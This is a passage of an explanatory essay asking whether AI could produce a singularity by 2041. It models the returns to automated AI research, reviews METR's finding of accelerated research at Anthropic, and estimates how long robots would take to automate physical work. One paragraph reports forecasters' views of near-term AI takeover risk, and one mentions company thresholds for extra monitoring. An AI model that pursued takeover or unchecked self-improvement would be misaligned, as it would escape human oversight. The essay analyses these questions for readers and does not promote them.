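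By this reasoning, Jones and Tonetti's low elasticity should make computing's share of spending shrink as computing gets cheaper, but information technology's share of investment has risen. This can happen because automation keeps moving new tasks to computers, even as cheaper computing lowers spending on the tasks they already do. The weak links therefore restrain growth only while the number of newly automated tasks stays modest.

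Quiggin is less dismissive than the title of his October essay suggests. In 2005 he thought the singularity wasn't near but didn't rule out unprecedented growth. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a second repost from late November, Quiggin (2026) writes that AI would take over the economy if superintelligent agents became a reality. He finds it "a bit more plausible" that AI will transform coding, mathematics and some other fields but leave most of the rest unchanged, with heavy losses for those who paid for the data centres. He adds that nobody can tell for sure.

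### The singularities that remain possible

If Walsh is right, there will be no intelligence explosion of the kind Good and Chalmers described. Technology could still create superhuman minds, which is half of Vinge's 1993 definition, but no post-human era would follow within weeks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rule out an economy without human input, which Growiec and Prettner call a singularity, but only as far ahead as they are willing to forecast. They told the AI Futures Project that 2027 would look much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They therefore do not forecast an ordinary 2041, and a transformation that takes "decades" and began in the early 2020s could be well advanced by then.

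Weak links permanently rule out Growiec and Prettner's singularity only if some essential work is never automated. Otherwise they delay it, and in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario it comes nearly two decades after the fifteen-year window ends.

The looser definitions of the singularity are compatible with gradual change. A change as large as electrification, spread over thirty years, could end human affairs as von Neumann knew them and meet Erden's requirement that the human condition change within a lifetime. Altman's singularity of 2026, a continuous exponential with no tipping point, is nearly the same as gradual change.

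## Does automating AI research make progress run away?

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI able to improve itself could overturn their forecast, and Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about how fast such improvement would go. If AI could already do everything human AI researchers do, and the world's stock of chips then stopped growing, better software would still let the same chips run more automated researchers, or better ones, which would improve the software again. Kokotajlo thinks progress would probably keep accelerating in this case. Erdil doubts it, because research also needs experiments, which require chips.

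Neither of them denies that AI speeds research up. If AI tripled the pace of a company's research and the pace then stayed there, the company would gain a great deal, but its progress wouldn't run away. Progress runs away only if it keeps increasing the pace of research.

### The returns to research effort

Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort since the field began. The faster easy ideas run out, the lower r is. If r is 0.5, total effort has to double twice for efficiency to double once.

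Now let research labour grow in step with efficiency, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. To double efficiency, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the last:

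2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter. If it is below 1, they get longer. These are the times in months if the first doubling takes six:

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 4.8 | 6 | 7.1 |
| Third | 3.8 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Fourth | 3.0 | 6 | 10.1 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 6 | 12.0 |
| First ten together | 26 | 60 | 148 |
| Infinitely many | 29 | Never | Never |

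With an r of 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, so an infinite number of doublings would take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months. Hyperbolic curves for the world economy reach infinity by the same kind of sum. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall below 1 before the 29 months were up, and the explosion would end. By then the same chips might be doing thousands of times as much.

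If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so progress doesn't run away. Even so, the chips would do a thousand times as much work after about twelve years.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Besiroglu, Erdil and their Epoch AI colleague Anson Ho compared the improvement of several kinds of software with the research behind it. They estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. The default settings of Epoch AI's GATE model amount to an r of about 0.44, or about 1.3 without its assumption that extra money buys extra researchers slowly.

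Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published its estimates the following year. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that r for AI is probably above 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought there was about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

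That range for r includes both runaway progress and slowing progress. If the first doubling takes six months, the series ends after 15 months with an r of 3.6 and after 55 months with an r of 1.2. With an r of 0.4, the second doubling takes 17 months and the third takes four years.

More historical data may not narrow the range much, because AI companies bought more chips throughout the period. Anyone who estimates r without accounting for the added chips will credit researchers with improvements that came partly from more and bigger experiments. The resulting r would be too high for a world in which the number of chips stops growing.

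### The case that experiments hold research back

An AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. If a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on waiting for training runs, making the thinking and coding instant would only double its speed.

*My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. The gain shrinks because engineering is only part of the research labour, and better algorithms also require computing power for experiments. Better algorithms supply perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

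The same point can go into the formula. Suppose research effort depends on labour with a weight of α and on experiments with a weight of 1 − α:

effort = labour^α × experiments^(1 − α)

If the number of experiments is fixed, doubling the AI workforce multiplies effort by only 2^α, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − α) times as long as the last. Progress now runs away only if r is above 1/α. If labour and experiments count equally, that threshold is 2. With the r of 1.5 that led to an explosion in 29 months, each doubling then takes 12% longer than the last. The formula also relies on an assumption that favours labour, which is that enough researchers can make up for any shortage of experiments. If they can't, experiments are a weak link like those in Jones and Tonetti's economy, and they limit how fast research can go.

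The best reply is that more efficient software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. Once a model of a given ability takes half as much computation to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. The number of experiments then grows along with labour, and r once again needs only to exceed 1.

This works if small experiments are informative. However, some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so a company may need tests close to the size of its best model, and that size keeps growing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu compared the two cases in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers could largely substitute for computing power. When they accounted for the growing size of the leading AI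 models, the two became complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other.

Better judgement would also help, as the AI Futures Model assumes. AI with better research taste than any person could learn more from the same experiments, catch bugs before a run starts and abandon failing runs early. That seems right, but it isn't clear that people use AI this way now. One Anthropic researcher, whom Luisa Rodriguez quotes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", an approach that uses more chips.

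AI systems that do research need chips to run on, in addition to the chips their experiments use. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on self-improving AI, wrote that self-improvement speeds up when a team starts asking for a quota of the company's Argon model instead of chips. The team must have decided that the model's work was worth more than extra experiments. But Argon runs on chips too, so the team is still choosing how to use a limited supply.

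### What METR found at Anthropic

Most of this argument was theoretical until METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff.

METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models, including three recent unreleased ones, on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Allowing for errors that the statistics don't cover, METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic had reported 1.7 shortly before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure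 is higher because it includes the unreleased models.

METR's best guess is that AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think any of them explains why it has lasted. The timing also fits AI assistance, since the pace changed around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. The pace has risen by 0.9 times its old level, so AI's share of the rise is about 0.7 times the old level. That is consistent with the 1.7-fold effect that Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecasts.

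Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. It has also criticised Anthropic before, judging in May that a company risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that Claude posed very little danger from automating research (METR, 2026). That record is a good reason to trust METR's judgement, but outsiders have little else to go on.

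Toby Ord has made the strongest public objection. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were only the part of the evidence that Anthropic left in, and that METR relied more on the rest. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the public data expecting to cast doubt on the result, but the data convinced him.

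The choice of test matters too. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, so the company may partly have been catching up. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. Coding is more relevant to AI research, but both indexes consist of tasks that are easy to mark. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

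A more basic limitation of the result as evidence for a runaway is that Anthropic's computing power kept growing in 2026. METR found only that training compute hadn't begun to grow *faster*. People also still direct most of the research. METR's report is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up progress a lot while chips keep arriving at the usual rate, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if they stopped arriving.

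A single change of slope also can't show whether progress has sped up once or will keep speeding up. AI progress has accelerated before for reasons other than automated research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that was likely to prevent further progress within a year. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

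Forecasters still reacted strongly. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the report makes him think superintelligence within one or two years is much more likely. Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that companies will build it within the next year. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, sees a material risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly and was surprised that so many people, including METR's team, were surprised.

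Anthropic had set a threshold for extra security and monitoring, which it would reach when AI helped it make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, it said the acceleration was below that level. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from the company's private numbers. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold, a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models.

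### What the companies report about themselves

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, reports no significant speed-up in the company's own research. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), the company surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked its models on an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards. That is 30% faster, but the difference could be chance.

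A few months of data can't rule out a real speed-up of 1.3, which is also the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. DeepMind and Anthropic may therefore differ less than their announcements suggest. Google also seemed to delegate less work to AI. AI wrote more than three quarters of DeepMind's production code, but agents completed only 11.9% of code changes on their own in September, up from 7.5% in April. DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to investment and computing power.

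Six weeks later DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. He may have been describing the models that came after Argon. But he gave no measurement, and he spoke while Google was trying to regain ground on its rivals, so DeepMind's index deserves more weight than his claim. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, takes a middle position in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, saying that AI agents already help researchers in various parts of model development but that the industry is "pretty far from the end state".

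Pichai also told Big Technology that every company is short of computing power, and that Google gives up cloud revenue to keep its AI researchers supplied. Google evidently still considers chips a serious limit on research, although Pichai added that some scarcity pushes researchers towards more efficient algorithms.

### From faster programmers to faster progress

Estimates of how much AI helps individual programmers and researchers vary far more than estimates of its effect on overall progress:

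| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial, early 2025 | Time that experienced open-source developers took | 19% longer with AI |
| METR's second trial, from August 2025 | Time that newly recruited developers took | About 4% less with AI |
| Anthropic's records, second quarter of 2026 | Code per engineer compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times as much |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | Staff members' own estimates | 4 times as productive |
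| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | The same, with its best internal model | About 12 times as productive |

The results differ partly because the trials began with much weaker AI than Anthropic's staff had by October 2026. They also differ because many developers who expected AI to help most stayed out of METR's second trial or held back tasks, since they might have had to work without it. METR (2026) concluded in February that the true speed-up could be much higher for the developers and tasks it had missed. Even for the newly recruited developers in the trial, the margin of error ran from 15% less time with AI to 9% more.

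Staff surveys have the opposite problem, because people can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In METR's first trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the April figure, if taken literally, would mean AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each working hour, including meetings. Redwood thought this very unlikely.

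The amount of code is recorded, but it isn't the same as the amount of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that an eightfold increase in code still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if coding has a weight of one third in research and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or twice as much research. But AI often writes long-winded code, and others at METR disagree with Kwa.

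AI can also speed up work by more than it increases the work's value. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, because time savings can overstate the benefit. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand. If they wouldn't have built it without AI, they would never have spent most of the time it appears to save.

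For a given speed-up in overall progress, runaway progress is more plausible if the staff surveys exaggerate productivity gains. Suppose AI makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and better algorithms normally supply 70% of progress. Algorithms must then be improving about twice as fast as they would without AI. If staff had to be 12 times as productive to achieve that, the weight of labour, α, is only log 2 ÷ log 12, or 0.28. With a fixed number of experiments, r would have to be above 3.6 for progress to run away. If staff were only 3 times as productive, α would be 0.63 and r would need to exceed only 1.6. This check is rough because the poll describes October, the pace covers a whole year, and new methods take time to reach a finished model. Still, a shortage of experiments would produce this pattern, in which very large gains in individual productivity only double the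 pace of a company's algorithmic progress.

### Measurements that could settle it by the end of 2028

The most direct test would be to give a fully automated research team a fixed set of chips and record each month how much computation it needs to train a model to the same score. If efficiency first doubles after six months, then after two years the software would be about 190 times as efficient with an r of 1.5, 16 times with an r of 1, and 10 times with an r of 0.8. Researchers could distinguish an r of 1.5 from an r of 0.8 without sophisticated statistics.

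Full automation may not arrive in time for that. AI company staff interviewed for an October report by the consultancy Gladstone AI expected fully self-improving AI within 3 to 12 months. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027. But a simple model that Kwa published in February, listed in METR's *Notes*, doesn't reach 99% automation until about 2032.

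Until then, the most useful comparison is between how much of the research AI does and how fast progress goes. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that by August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and took some part in more than 90% of it. If the share it leads rises to three quarters while progress stays at about twice the old pace, something other than labour must be holding research back. If progress reaches four and then eight times the old pace while chips still arrive at the usual rate, the bottleneck argument will be hard to defend.

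Companies could also learn a lot about how much experiments matter from how they already ration chips. When one team's allocation doubles and a similar team's doesn't, they can compare what the two teams discover. Pichai said that Google's present supply reflects decisions he made in 2024, so companies can't do much to increase their total supply at short notice. That makes it easier to separate the effect of better software from that of more hardware, provided that companies publish the figures or let a group like METR publish them with most of the evidence intact. The same measurements at OpenAI and Google would show whether Anthropic is typical.

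A deliberate slowdown could make the public evidence harder to interpret. In September Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they do slow down, test scores may flatten for reasons unrelated to r. To outsiders, a company that is holding back would look much like one that has run out of chips for its experiments.

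## How long physical work would take to automate after mental work

If AI research began to accelerate itself, the world would soon have much better software but about the same number of robots. People would still have to rewire buildings and lift patients. That hardly matters for Good's definition of the singularity, which concerns intellectual activities. But the economy without human input that Growiec and Prettner describe can't exist until machines do the physical work too.

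The delay depends on how long engineers take to make machines that can handle the physical world as well as people do, and how long factories then take to build enough of them. People who expect a long delay mostly doubt that engineers can make such machines quickly, while those who expect a short one have mostly calculated how fast the factories could multiply.

### Why movement is hard for machines

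Machines do better at mathematics than at movement, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox, partly because movement takes more computing power. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) roughly estimates that a language model needs 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second for reasoning tasks, while a robot needs 10^15 to 10^18 for skilled handling or finding its way around. By these estimates, physical work would take between a hundred and ten million times as much computing as reasoning.

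Robots also lack training data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had been recording how hard a hand squeezes a wet glass. Companies now collect this data by having people steer robots by remote control, which yields one hour of data for each hour of work. Simulation takes less labor but has to match the real world closely. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), the speed of progress is likely to depend on the supply of good training data and on how well developers combine it with simulation.

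Reliability is another obstacle. If a robot unloads a dishwasher with 50 items in it and handles each one correctly 99% of the time, it will finish only about 60% of loads without a mistake. At 99.9%, it will finish about 95%. A person can correct a bad paragraph before anyone sees it, but a dropped plate stays broken, and dropping a patient does far more serious harm. Alberto Rodriguez, who works on the Atlas humanoid at Boston Dynamics, calls reliability the biggest problem holding robot companies back, according to Telegraf.news' *Заменят ли роботы-гуманоиды людей на заводах в 2026 году?*. Learned behaviour also makes safety testing harder, and International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* calls for certified robots and clear rules on liability for injuries.

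Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), thinks these obstacles will fall once AI can do all mental work (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). He points out that machines have long been able to do skilled physical work when someone competent controls them. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and later used similar machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery.

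Controlling a machine from a distance is a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could, by definition, operate a robot. But most definitions of AGI are looser. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows an AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks in every desk job, and an AI could easily meet that standard without being able to thread a needle. Binder's argument therefore shortens the delay mainly by measuring it from a more demanding definition of AGI.

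### Brooks on dexterity

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, thinks that today's humanoid robots won't become dexterous no matter how many billions companies spend training them. 24 Chasa's *Учени*, citing an Associated Press report, says that speakers at a humanoids conference in California quoted his essay. His argument is mainly about touch. Developers train robots largely on video of people at work, and a video of someone buttoning a shirt doesn't record what the fingers feel. Cosima du Pasquier, whose company Haptica Robotics makes touch sensors for robots, told the same conference that many serious scientific problems remain.

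Binder's best counterexample is the split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch. Amputees farm and weld with it, so a good enough brain can evidently do a lot of work with a very poor hand. But those amputees can still sense with the rest of their bodies, and nobody would choose a hook for nursing or for wiring a junction box.

Brooks's claim is about today's humanoids. If he is right, the billions spent on them will be wasted, but a robot with better touch sensors and years of recordings from those sensors could still succeed by 2041. His argument supports a delay of years while someone builds the sensors and collects the data, rather than a permanent limit.

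### Robots in 2026

Deloitte expected the number of robots installed in factories to pass 5 million in 2025 and perhaps reach 5.5 million in 2026. Most of these are arms that repeat preprogrammed motions. Programming them is expensive, and the motions don't work when the next object is in a slightly different place.

Binder reports that general-purpose robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. They learned from recordings of people operating the same kind of robot. Ege Erdil, whose median estimate for full automation is 2040, expects robots to fold laundry at close to human speed in 2027. That would be real progress on Moravec's paradox because cloth is floppy and lies differently each time, though mistakes with laundry do little harm.

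Humanoid robots are getting cheaper. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized one. But *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the longer calculation behind Binder's article, puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because companies make few of them and do a lot of custom engineering.

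How quickly a robot pays for itself depends on its price, speed and reliability. The robot in Binder's example costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. A $200,000 robot that worked a quarter as fast as a person and spent half its time out of service would take about six years, by which time it might well have worn out. Companies would order millions of the first robot but would buy the second mostly for demonstrations. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, the forecaster Ľuboš Saloky describes humanoids as still experimental because of their high energy use, low speed, cost, and immature perception and dexterity.

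### Driverless cars

Driving was an unusually good candidate for automation because cars already existed, roads have rules and maps, and cameras can record other drivers all day. Google began its driverless car project, now Waymo, in 2009.

Seventeen years later, the cars give more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in November 2026. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But those miles, driven over years, are less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in one year.

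On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It paused its driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but its cars kept working on city streets. A human driver who knows almost nothing about a particular construction site still understands that a line of police cars holding back traffic means stop.

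This history shows how long it can take to handle the last rare situations, even when the machine is already better than people on average. But it is a poor measure of the delay after AI automates mental work, because Waymo's engineers had much weaker AI during those years. Software that understood the world as well as a good office worker would probably have worked out what the police wanted. Regulators might still have asked for evidence, and better software would not have made road tests any shorter.

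### A model with an 81-year delay

Bara's paper uses Moravec's paradox to estimate when work would be automated. It adapts a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AGI can do any task given enough computing power, so machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on. Bara's version assumes that physical work takes far more computing power to automate than mental work.

In the numerical example, an hour of human mental work takes 10^14 operations to replace and an hour of physical work takes 10^21, which is ten million times as many. The economy has 10^9 hours of labour a year. Machines can therefore take over mental work when the world's AI computing reaches 10^14 × 10^9, or 10^23 operations a year, and physical work when it reaches 10^30. The supply starts at 10^22 operations a year in 2025 and grows by 22% a year. The wait is:

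years = ln(operations needed ÷ operations available now) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The supply has to grow tenfold to automate mental work, which takes 11.5 years, and a hundred-million-fold to automate physical work, which takes 92 years.

The supply of AI computing has been growing much faster than 22% a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The newest figure, dated 29 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is lower. It shows that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

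| Yearly growth in computing | Mental work | Physical work | Delay between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (Bara) | 11.5 years | 92 years | 81 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 20 years | 18 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 17 years | 15 years |
| 3.3-fold | 1.9 years | 15 years | 13 years |

Most of the 92 years come from the growth rate. But computing probably won't grow 2.5-fold every year for twenty years either, because Besiroglu estimates that the world can afford only 1,000 to 10,000 times more of it. If it grows 2.5-fold a year for ten years, or about 10,000-fold in total, and by 22% a year after that, machines take over physical work in 56 years.

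The thresholds are much less reliable than the growth rate. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing at about 10^22 operations a second, but the example uses the same number for a whole year, or 32 million seconds. The yearly figure can't be right. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a server with eight current chips performs about 3 × 10^16 operations a second, so one server could perform the example's yearly total for the whole world in four days.

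If we use the introduction's figure, the world's computing supply is about 3 × 10^29 operations a year. The threshold for mental work equals ten seconds of computing at that rate, and the threshold for physical work equals only about three years.

The example's labour force is also tiny. A billion hours a year is about 500,000 full-time workers, fewer than many large cities have. If we assume a round figure of one billion physical workers, the threshold for physical work rises 2,000-fold.

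The last uncertain input is the amount of computation needed for an hour's work. Bara's figure of 10^21 operations an hour is about 3 × 10^17 a second, near the top of the paper's range for robots. The bottom of that range, 10^15 a second, is also Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the whole human brain, from a 2020 study that *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* relies on. Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of 10,000.

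These are the waits for physical work as each correction is added to the one before:

| Assumptions | 22% growth a year | 2.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 92 years | 20 years |
| Supply of 10^22 operations a second | 6 years | 1.3 years |
| Also, a billion physical workers | 44 years | 10 years |
| Also, 10^15 operations a second for each worker | 16 years | 3.4 years |

The model's estimates range from about one year to 92 years, too wide a range to date the automation of physical work. At recent growth rates, though, the corrected versions all give ten years or less, so a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't delay robots for long. The number of operations also doesn't show whether anyone knows how to write the program that uses them.

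Bara's theoretical result doesn't depend on these numbers. If machines can never do some essential physical task, workers keep a fixed share of income, half in the example, however much computing there is. The economy can still grow explosively. Output in the example is the square root of the product of mental and physical work, so if computing grows 2.5-fold a year, output grows by about 58% a year even though people do all the physical work. This happens because the formula lets additional mental work make up for a shortage of physical work without limit. Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model allows much less of this substitution, and on their view a shortage of robots would hold growth back.

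### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued in 2025 that the delay would be short. In what they called an industrial explosion, AI would first direct human workers, who could do skilled jobs by following its instructions, and then design robots that build more robots. The number of people would then no longer limit production, because the economy could manufacture its own workers.

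Binder has since calculated how fast this could go. The American government publishes tables of what each industry buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore goes into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. The latest detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017. Other statistics record the machines and buildings that each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. Binder replaces wages with the cost of robots and computing, then works out the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself with no new technology.

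Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building more factories would be pointless without people to staff them. Once robots can staff them, the economy can reinvest nearly everything. In the central case, with a $30,000 robot and factories running at emergency levels, output grows at a continuous rate of 0.788 a year, which doubles it in about ten and a half months. Less favourable assumptions slow it surprisingly little:

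| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Central case | About 10½ months |
| Construction delays included | Well under 2 years |
| Only half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Robots and computing cost 10 times as much, factories no busier than now | Just over 2 years |

These rates apply to an economy already full of robot factories, which doesn't exist yet. Binder has also modelled the transition to such an economy. At first, investors would bid against one another for machine tools and builders, so physical goods would get more expensive, and factories might hire more people. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity supply would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within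 a few years.

The physical limits seem further off than one might expect. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in the cost of ore would do little harm. Over the first several doublings, extracting copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two or three times as much equipment, which would lower the yearly growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the size with today's methods would use up most of what is left. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck, because power stations take so much equipment to build and so long to recoup what went into them.

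Chip production may be harder to expand than the tables suggest. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suspects that the most advanced chip factories would be the first thing to hold growth back, because they have long lead times and a complicated supply chain. According to the reply, chips are too small a share of the economy's equipment to matter much, and the economy could simply build more of them, although nobody had yet checked this in detail. But chips could still hold back growth despite their small share if more spending couldn't make their production expand faster.

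A few tasks that resist automation wouldn't stop the explosion immediately either. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. Nearly everyone would have to retrain for the remaining work. That is plausible if the work is holding a cable in place on an assembly line and much less plausible if it is surgery, but the explosion Binder describes depends far more on factory workers and excavator drivers than on surgeons.

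The main gap in Binder's case is the assumption that AI can already run robots well enough to replace people. Binder then asks how quickly those robots would multiply. The answer is good evidence that factories wouldn't cause a delay of many decades, but it doesn't address Brooks's doubt that robots will have the necessary skill. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought work, expects AI to speed up research less in fields that need slow or costly experiments. Robotics is partly such a field, because simulated robots can practise thousands of times faster than real ones, but finding out how quickly a gripper wears out eventually requires physical tests.

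A rough count of robots gives a minimum time for automating physical work worldwide. Replacing a billion full-time physical workers would take about 230 million robots if each worked around the clock as fast as a person. If factories build 20 million in the fourth year after AGI and double production each year after that, the total passes 230 million in the seventh year. Specialised machines such as driverless lorries would lower the number needed, while breakdowns would raise it.

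### Forecasts about robots

People who sell or study robots today expect slower progress than that, though most of them aren't assuming that AGI will come first.

At the Boao Forum in China in March 2026, Wang Xiaogang, who chairs Daxiao Robotics, said that humanoid robots could break through to mass adoption in as little as two years. Shao Hao of the phone maker Vivo's robotics lab thought it would take closer to ten. CNA's *When will humanoid robots go mainstream?* reports that both estimates depended on getting enough data. Wang expects simulation to supply it, while Shao doubts that anyone can collect enough cheaply. Shao's caution is more informative than Wang's optimism because both men work for companies that would benefit from optimism.

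Researchers at a major robotics conference in 2025 debated whether humanoid robots would replace human workers by 2050. Most agreed that human-level dexterity needs much more research, according to Gestión's *¿Pueden los robots humanoides reemplazar a los humanos para 2050?*. They disagreed about whether the robots would then replace people or mostly work alongside them.

The World Economic Forum looked only as far as 2031. According to Asianet Newsable's *Robotics' Future Hinges on Tech Innovation, Public Trust*, it thinks the most likely outcomes are that robotics grows steadily in controlled places such as ports, warehouses and mines, or that people lose interest after too many broken promises. It considers robots that help people in healthcare and construction a distant prospect, though these are two of the fields where a physical singularity would most depend on them.

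The market research firm Berg Insight expects companies to ship 26 million humanoids a year worldwide by 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects yearly US sales to pass one million only after 2036, Telegraf.news reports. Even if Berg's 26 million humanoids worked day and night at human speed, they would replace only about 114 million full-time workers. On Berg's forecast, people would still do most of the world's physical work in 2041.

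The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is of limited help here. Even the slowest of the three scenarios it considered for 2030 has robots in some homes that make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional human guidance. The panel's AGI question excludes physical work, so any delay for robots has to be added to dates that are already late.

### What the delay does to a date of 2041

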